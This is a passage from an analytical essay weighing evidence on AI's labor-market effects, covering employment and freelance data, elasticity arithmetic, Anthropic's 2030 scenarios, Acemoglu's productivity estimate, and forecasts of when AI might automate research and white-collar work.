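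The most precise evidence of no effect comes from Denmark. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, programmers and customer-support staff, and linked the answers to government records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, AI had changed pay and hours by no more than a percent or two on average. Users said they saved only about 3% of their working time, or an hour a week, which is too little to expect a large effect. The study covers 2023 and 2024, before agents could do much office work, and it follows people who already had jobs.

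The broadest evidence comes from the Budget Lab at Yale, which has tracked how quickly the mix of occupations in the US is changing since 2025. It measures the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. Its first report found the change since ChatGPT only slightly faster than the one after the internet spread in the 1990s. Its latest analysis, from October 14, 2026, again found no clear effect of AI on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). These findings are good evidence against an upheaval but weak evidence against smaller effects. If 600,000 clerks had moved to other occupations, the measure would have risen by only about 0.4 percentage points, and it moves by several points in three years anyway.

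In a July study from Apollo, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Claude to do. They report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations that use AI most, but no detectable change in employment. They conclude that firms are taking the gains from AI through lower pay rather than fewer workers.

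The details make that conclusion doubtful. The decline was 24.3% for service workers and 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, while top earners saw no significant effect. If AI were holding down pay for office work, it would probably affect lawyers and analysts before the lowest-paid service workers. Low-wage workers got unusually large raises during the labor shortages of 2021 and 2022, and a return to normal afterwards could produce a similar pattern. The payroll study, which uses individual pay records, found little change in base pay.

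Official figures show little disruption across the workforce as a whole. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and the rate in management and professional occupations has typically been about half the national rate in the mid-2020s. Hiring has been weak, however. US employers hired about 3.3% of the workforce each month in 2025, down from about 4.5% at the peak in early 2022. When few people quit and few firms hire, it is hard to find a first job even though existing workers are safe, and this can happen whether or not AI is involved.

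In September, the labor economist Guy Berger saw growing evidence that the 2026 recovery in the US job market had regained momentum (Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*). The October data were slightly weaker than September's but still better than the summer's (Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (10/22)*). If overall hiring recovers in the coming months and young accountants and programmers don't benefit, a weak economy will be a much less convincing explanation for their difficulties.

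### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Announced layoffs get far more attention than any of these studies. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts them monthly, found that US employers cited AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025, or less than 5%. AI's share of all layoffs is far smaller, because US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month, mostly without announcing it.

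Counts of layoffs attributed to AI are weak evidence of how many workers it has replaced, because companies choose what reasons to give. A chief executive whose sales are falling would rather tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. Another may have replaced people with AI but call it a reorganization to avoid public criticism. Companies seem to be more cautious when their answers could have legal consequences. In March 2025 New York State added a question about automation to the form that employers must file before mass layoffs, and in the first few months no employer answered yes.

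A company that says it cut 1,000 jobs "because of AI" might mean that agents now do the work, that customers have switched to an AI product, or that it needs the money for data centers. Only in the first case has AI automated those jobs. In the third, the company might need the staff as much as ever, and it might hire again if AI spending fell.

Some companies also announce that AI is replacing workers before they know that it works. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. The next year its chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. It kept using the assistant, so the automation hadn't failed, but it would have been wrong to count 700 jobs as gone.

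The most serious problem with layoff counts is that they leave out jobs that firms never advertise. In both the payroll records and Kaymak's data, firms are hiring fewer people, but exposed workers are not losing jobs faster than before. AI could therefore substantially reduce entry-level employment while layoffs attributed to it stayed close to zero.

### Freelance work

Freelance markets should react sooner than payrolls, because a client who decides to use AI doesn't post the job. Early estimates of the decline vary widely. In one study of 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023, postings for work that AI could easily do fell by 21% relative to manual work after ChatGPT's release (The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*). Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes another study, in which freelancers in occupations exposed to AI had 2% fewer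 contracts and 5% lower earnings. The estimates differ partly because many postings never lead to a contract, so postings can fall a long way before freelancers lose much income.

Job postings on Upwork, the largest freelance marketplace, have fallen steeply in recent counts. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese press report, cites data from the analytics company Vollna showing that postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories in 2025, including by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for all postings. Upwork's management has said that AI is hurting contracts of $500 or less, which are often for small translations, posters and website changes that clients can now make themselves.

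Spending on Upwork has fallen much less than the number of postings. Upwork (2026) reported $914 million of work sold in the third quarter, down from about $1 billion a year earlier, and described a shift toward larger clients and more complex projects. This would be expected if AI took the small jobs first. But Upwork also competes with other marketplaces and has other reasons to pursue large clients, so AI may not account for the whole decline.

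Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, of UCLA's business school, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to AI. In exposed categories, a freelancer's education, experience and client ratings together became about 7.8% less predictive of who got hired after ChatGPT's release, while the freelancer's hourly rate became more predictive. If AI lets an average writer produce good copy, clients have less reason to pay for an excellent one. Experienced freelancers could therefore lose income even where the number of contracts holds up.

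The latest study, Upwork and OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published on November 10, reports that demand is shifting between kinds of work, that clients want new combinations of skills, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) details the budget finding. Among similar postings from the same month, those related to AI had fixed-price budgets about 52% higher but offered hourly rates only 1.5% higher. On hourly contracts, AI-related work took about 41% more hours in the first 90 days, so clients are paying for bigger projects rather than better-paid hours.

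Both companies benefit from the message that AI creates work for freelancers, but the comparison doesn't establish it. It compares one kind of posting with another, so it would give the same result whether the total amount of work was growing or shrinking. For example, a client who once paid ten people $100 each for small jobs and now pays one person $600 to set up an AI system has raised the average budget but cut total spending by 40%. Vollna's counts and Upwork's own sales suggest that the total has been shrinking.

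### How large an effect the records could have missed

The household survey behind the official unemployment rate can't reliably detect a monthly change smaller than about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly 340,000 people. The survey is even less precise for small groups. With 2,000 recent graduates in the sample and a true unemployment rate of 6%, the margin of error is about one percentage point either way, and about 1.5 points when comparing two summers. AI could have put one in a hundred recent graduates out of work without Fairlie and Wu detecting it.

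The payroll study gives a rough upper limit on job losses among young workers. About 12 million Americans aged 22 to 25 have jobs. If two-fifths of them work in exposed occupations, that is 4.8 million people, and without the 19% gap it would be about 5.9 million. The difference of 1.1 million is less than 0.7% of the US labor force. The real loss is probably much smaller, because AI may not have caused the whole gap, the ADP sample exaggerates it, and many would-be junior analysts have found other work.

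Among workers of all ages, employment grew by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 6% overall. If a fifth of the roughly 160 million employed Americans work in those occupations, growth at the average rate would have meant about 600,000 more jobs there. The records are therefore compatible with AI having removed anywhere from no jobs on balance to perhaps a million, but not with anything like the ten million extra unemployed at the low end of Amodei's forecast. If the payroll gap kept widening by four percentage points every eleven months, it would reach about 36% by his deadline of May 2030. That would be a disaster for many young people, but it would still be less than half and confined to one age group.

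None of this is evidence of a plateau in the technology, since models improved faster than ever while employment hardly changed. Delay is a better explanation for the small change in employment. Large firms often make offers to graduates the autumn before the job starts, so hiring in summer 2026 reflects what managers thought of the models available in 2025. According to Stanford HAI, 88% of surveyed organizations used AI in 2025, but the share using agents was below 10% in almost every business function. Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that about ten people with AI could now handle much of the council's analytical work, EconoTimes reports. But governments and companies rarely reorganize as soon as such a change becomes possible.

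However, delay can be used to explain away any absence of job losses. The effect may instead stay small, for example because cheaper work creates enough new demand, or because most of the job still needs a person. If job losses are only delayed, then unlike in those cases, employment should fall first and furthest in the firms that use agents most as agents spread, and the gap should move up from 25-year-olds to people in their thirties. If agents were in everyday use across most offices for two or three years and neither had happened, delay would no longer be a plausible explanation.

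Trials could show employers a plateau years before employment records do. METR can repeat its November pilot with each new model, giving one group the new model and the other its predecessor. If the speed-up shrank from 1.8 to 1.3 and then to 1.1 on a range of office tasks, the gains in working speed from new models would be running out.

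## Economic models, expert surveys and forecasts

Forecasting what future models will do to jobs requires a theory of how AI capability affects employment, because trials and employment records can only measure the effects of models that already exist. The forecast depends heavily on how much more of a service people buy when it gets cheaper.

### From cheaper work to more or fewer jobs

Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that take equal time, and labor is the only cost. AI learns to do nine of them at negligible cost, and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, so the price falls tenfold. What happens next depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price. If *e* is constant, customers buy 10^e times as much as before. Each unit needs a tenth of the labor, so employment is multiplied by

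10^e / 10 = 10^(e−1)

With *e* at 0.5, customers buy about three times as much, and employment falls to 32% of its old level. With *e* at 1, they buy ten times as much, and employment doesn't change. With *e* at 1.5, they buy about 32 times as much, and employment triples. The table extends this calculation to AI taking over one task after another.

| Tasks AI does | Employment if e = 0.5 | If e = 1 | If e = 1.5 |
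|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 of 10 | 71% | 100% | 141% |
| 8 of 10 | 45% | 100% | 224% |
| 9 of 10 | 32% | 100% | 316% |
| All 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Extra sales create more work for people only while a person still does the tenth task. In the last column, employment peaks just before it disappears, so rising employment in an exposed occupation doesn't prove that the occupation is safe. If AI stalled at nine tasks, it might even create jobs in an occupation that slightly better AI would eliminate.

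The example assumes that AI's work is free and that customers get the whole saving, and both assumptions favor workers. If AI's nine tasks together cost a tenth of the old price, the price falls only fivefold, and *e* has to be above 1.43 to keep everyone employed. If employers or AI developers keep the saving as profit, customers have no reason to buy more, and employment falls to 10% of its original level whatever *e* is.

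The elasticity of demand also changes over time. The economist James Bessen found that machines replaced 98% of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century, yet the number of US weavers grew because people bought so much more cloth once it was cheap. When most people had all the cloth they wanted, further automation cut jobs. Nobody has measured the elasticity of demand for office work after a tenfold fall in price. Cheaper tax preparation won't make a household file more than one return a year, but cheaper legal advice might well lead it to ask a lawyer ten times as many questions.

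### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

The most detailed recent attempt to turn AI capability into job numbers is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Anthropic's economists and the academics Anton Korinek and Charles Jones. It divides the US workforce into "cognitive" occupations and all others, and assumes that AI affects only the first group. Each scenario specifies how much of the economy's human work AI can affect, how often people use it for that work, how much it speeds up each task, and how much it does alone. It also specifies how many new tasks appear and how easily displaced workers find other jobs.

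| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all human work that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use it | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Change in cognitive jobs since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
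| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% (normal level) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Cognitive occupations cover 62% of workers and, like the official job categories, include more than white-collar work. In the extreme scenario, more than one in five cognitive jobs disappear within three and a half years, or about 21 million jobs if 160 million Americans are employed. The economy grows by 15% a year, and pay in the other occupations ends up a third higher than it would have been without AI.

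Only this scenario reaches the 10–20% unemployment Amodei warned of, and only the low end of that range. The model can't test his claim about entry-level jobs because it doesn't distinguish workers by age. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three scenarios and say that none can be ruled out today. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide for general readers, adds that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself.

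Forecasts of job losses also depend on assumptions about how quickly wages adjust. Korinek and colleagues assume that cognitive wages close half the distance to their new market level each year. If wages adjusted at once in the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive jobs would end up 42% lower than without AI, but only 1.3% of the jobs would be lost. With the same technology but wages that hardly adjusted, pay would hold up and 28.5% of the jobs would be lost.

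The model is also more likely to predict shrinking occupations because it sets the elasticity between tasks at 0.5. When AI makes a task cheaper, total spending on that task falls and the money moves to work that AI can't do. According to Anthropic, some of the economists who reviewed a draft questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all. Others thought that the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, or that the modest one understated what was already visible in the data. More than one thought the model underestimated how far AI could speed up technological progress. In the model, physical work limits the pace of research, so even in the extreme case AI adds well under 1% to labor productivity by speeding up research.

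Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on. Employment may not reveal it, since it barely differs between the scenarios before 2028. AI's share of all human work should differ sooner. It was 1.4% in mid-2026 (10% of 14%), and the paper's growth curves imply about 2.2%, 3.9% and 7.5% across the three scenarios by January 2028.

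### Acemoglu's low estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024, made the best-known low estimate earlier that year. Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise US productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, in total. The method multiplies four numbers:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

Language models could affect 19.9% of tasks, according to researchers' 2023 ratings. Within ten years, using AI would be profitable for 23% of those, or about 4.6% of all tasks. It would save 27% of the labor on those tasks, based on the average from two early experiments, and labor made up 57% of their costs. Even if AI did that 4.6% of tasks entirely and demand didn't grow, only about one job in twenty would disappear.

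The arithmetic is correct, but two of the inputs are outdated. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, in which a firm had to pay for a custom system to do a task such as inspecting its bread. A language model does thousands of different tasks without being rebuilt for each one. The 27% comes from people using chatbots from 2023 or earlier, not agents that work alone for hours. If the profitable share is 60% and the labor saving is 50%, the same formula gives 3.4%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other values into Acemoglu's framework in 2024 and got a median of about 0.7% *a year*, roughly ten times his estimate.

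AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Acemoglu's figure with scenarios from Korinek in which the economy grows by up to 18% a year. The first disagreement it identifies is about which jobs AI can automate. That seems right, but the contrast makes the dispute look stranger than it is, because Acemoglu estimated the effect of the AI that existed, while Korinek asked what would follow if AI came to do nearly everything. In the modest scenario at the bottom of Korinek and colleagues' range, AI does 4% of human work by 2030 and adds 1.6% to GDP, which they call only slightly higher than Acemoglu's estimate.

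### If capability froze today

Acemoglu's estimate would hardly change if AI stopped improving now, because he modeled early language models spreading through the economy over a decade and assumed little improvement in them. Today's models are far better, so if progress plateaus in late 2026, his estimate is closer to a minimum than a central estimate.

By a rough estimate, a plateau would prevent about three-quarters of the job losses in the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios. In the published results, the fall in cognitive employment is 40–50% of the rise in AI's share of cognitive work, counting only work that AI does alone and subtracting new human tasks. If those ratios held and AI could still affect only 14% of human work in 2030, but adoption and everything else followed each scenario, job losses in the three scenarios would be roughly 0.3% instead of 0.5%, 1.5% instead of 3.9%,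 and 5% instead of 21.5%.

However, the 14% measures current use rather than capability. It is the share of working time spent on tasks for which people already used Claude substantially in late 2025, with assistance counted at half. Today's models can do more than that. Korinek and colleagues chose 20%, 30% and 50% to span published ratings, from 2024 or earlier, of what language models could feasibly do. If the true figure for capability is already 30%, the substantial scenario needs little further technical progress. Firms would only have to adopt existing models, and about 4% of cognitive jobs could be lost even if AI research stopped completely.

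Similarly, in the ten-task example, a freeze in AI progress protects the occupation only if AI can't already do the tenth task. If it can and employers haven't noticed, they can still replace workers once they do.

### Two Stanford reports on the same period

Two bodies at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published broad assessments in 2026 whose main findings seem to contradict each other. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* found no plateau in capability. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), the project from which the Index grew, convenes an expert panel every five years to assess the field, and it concluded in November that scaling was meeting limits.

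Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, reports that agents' success rate on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3%, and that agents solved 93% of cybersecurity problems, up from 15% in 2024. Models still did poorly at multi-step planning and financial analysis, which matter more to offices than most of the tests they had mastered. These results are as of April, before much of the year's progress.

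The AI100 panel, which had 12 members and was chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, described limits to the current way of building AI but did not forecast a plateau. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel found that developers were running short of new high-quality data and that compute for frontier models cost too much. It expected smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to take over. Results can keep improving after one method reaches its limits if developers change the method. The last of the panel's 12 main conclusions, listed by Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, is that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did.

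The two bodies disagree more sharply about the economy. The panel wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way" because its effects did not show up in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. Lynch writes that disruption of the workforce has "moved from prediction to reality", and that surveyed executives plan larger staff cuts than they have made so far. Here too, the two bodies are mostly looking at different things. A fall in hiring of young programmers can be real and still be far too small to affect national statistics, and the Index's own economics chapter describes the macroeconomic evidence as early and mixed.

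They also count benefits differently. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to US consumers by early 2026. Much of that value comes from free tools, so it isn't counted in GDP or in the company returns the panel looked at.

The Index deserves more weight on the question of a plateau because it measures capability directly. The panel's remark about the cost of compute is a judgment about what developers can afford, and so far they have kept paying. Its remark about returns has held up better, though Anthropic, one of the developers, made an operating profit in the second quarter.

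### How soon forecasters expect full automation

The prominent forecast with the shortest timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than replace its AI researchers with the world's best people. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

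Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. From this they calculate that AI alone multiplies the pace by 1.7. They then tried several ways of extending the trend. Extrapolating "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try, gives July to September 2027. Using employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to the runs that match METR's figure, gives February 2027. The agreement among these dates is less reassuring because most of the methods rely on evidence about one company, much of it from METR's report.

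In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues conclude that the model was wrong, but the measurement might be wrong instead. Suppose someone trusted the 4% and thought METR would report such a speed-up 90% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. After reading the report, that person should put the chance that it is real at only 27% (0.036/0.132). People who had less faith in the August model should move further towards believing the speed-up is real. Still, a jump this large, based on one partly redacted report, calls for more caution than the update's title shows in placing the intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all".

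Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast the same week. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, citing AI's rapid advance in mathematics as a major reason. The change matters because Patel had made the strongest argument that models were poor employees. Their inability to learn on the job is still an unsolved problem, so his new forecast depends on somebody solving it or on it mattering less than he thought.

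*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other revisions that followed METR's report and includes a section on the many people who remain sceptical. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, expects very rapid progress very soon. He wants developers to pause until safety and security are in better shape, which would create a deliberate plateau.

Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, which builds practice environments for AI, gave a later forecast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). He put about a 20% chance on an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. If both figures described the same event, its chance would be about 10% a year until 2029 and then about 4% a year until 2040. That drop would make sense if compute growth slows from 2028, as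 the supply figures suggest.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan dispute what such dates mean for society. They call AI transformative, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think people and organizations will set the pace of AI's effects, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

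Anthropic's scenarios can help quantify this view. If AI had the extreme scenario's capability but the modest scenario's adoption, it would do 10% of human work in 2030 (20% of 50%), slightly less than in the substantial scenario. Slow adoption could thus cancel most of the difference between good and extraordinary AI, at least for a few years.

The same calculation for the AI Futures Project's forecast gives a less reassuring result. If AI could do all cognitive work at the start of 2028, and adoption followed the fastest path that Korinek and colleagues consider, AI would be doing about a quarter of that work then and 60% by the start of 2030. The AI Futures Project would probably object that even this is too slow, because AI that outperformed every manager could also reorganize firms, or start new ones that never hired office staff. The two camps mainly disagree about whether slow institutions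 would hold back AI that capable, and experience with the AI of 2026 doesn't settle the question.

### What surveys add

In the largest survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 of them in late 2023. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked instead about the full automation of every occupation, they gave 2116. The two dates should be close, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. The 69-year gap probably arose because the word "occupation" makes people think of particular jobs and the obstacles in each. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey the year before. Because the answers are so sensitive to wording and recent news, they are better evidence of researchers' current mood than of when automation will happen.

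Economists used to be calmer about AI than AI experts were. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed both groups about the US economy and asked for their reasoning, because there had been little systematic work on their views or the reasons behind them. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) write that AI will "probably generate major changes" in the US economy, but that the nature, timing and size of those changes are highly uncertain. The word "probably" is notable because Douglas Elmendorf used to run the Congressional Budget Office, where the job was to produce cautious forecasts.

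Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. About 24% thought AI could already build a working software product as well as a professional, and 52% expected it to run a small online business without employees by 2030. The median respondent expected AI to handle six of eight listed tasks by then, but people to use it for only 40% of what it could do. The economists then ran their model on the answers of the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median result was a 4.2% fall in cognitive employment by 2030, and the middle half of results ranged from 1% to 9%.

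The public disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. About 30% of respondents thought AI would save no time on tasks suited to it, while 49% thought it would at least halve the time. Most people have no special knowledge of AI, but many know how their own workplace adopts new software, which may be why they have higher expectations for the technology than for how much it will be used.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

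*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made enough numerical predictions for its creators to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, what the scenario expected in a year takes about 18 months. They graded their own work, but they published an unflattering result, which few forecasters do. The result also depends on the method, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75% even with the original data.

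The group's dates have since moved in both directions. By the start of 2026 its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had pushed back his median for an "automated coder" to late 2029. This milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought his median forward to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only a slight change in August and were somewhat more confident. Three months later they expected a harder milestone, the superhuman researcher, in 2027. Frequent revision is honest, but a forecast that can move by more than a year in three months is too unstable to base a career choice on.

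Kokotajlo's older forecast, an imagined history of AI up to 2026 that he wrote in 2021, did well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that a reader who missed the date could have taken it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" account of what happened. That judgment is not independent, because the blog's author helped write *AI 2027*. People also remember this forecast because it turned out well, so it shows that good long-range forecasts are possible but not how to recognize one in advance.

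Superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction in other fields, have done worse on AI because they underestimated its progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, they gave about a 2% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI experts gave about 9%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

Predictions about jobs have mostly overestimated the effect of automation. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two, and gave accountants a 94% chance of being automatable. The number of accountants in the US grew over the next ten years. Frey and Osborne were estimating what technology could do, but many readers took the 47% as a forecast of unemployment.

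Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Radiologists are still in demand, and Hinton has since said he was wrong about the timing and had meant only reading images. Radiologists also consult with other doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses. AI learned to do much of the image reading. The price of a scan hardly fell, but hospitals still ordered more scans.

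Acemoglu's forecast runs until 2034, so nobody can score it yet. Amodei's runs until May 2030. The AI Futures Project's will be the first of the three that can be tested, on the last day of 2027.
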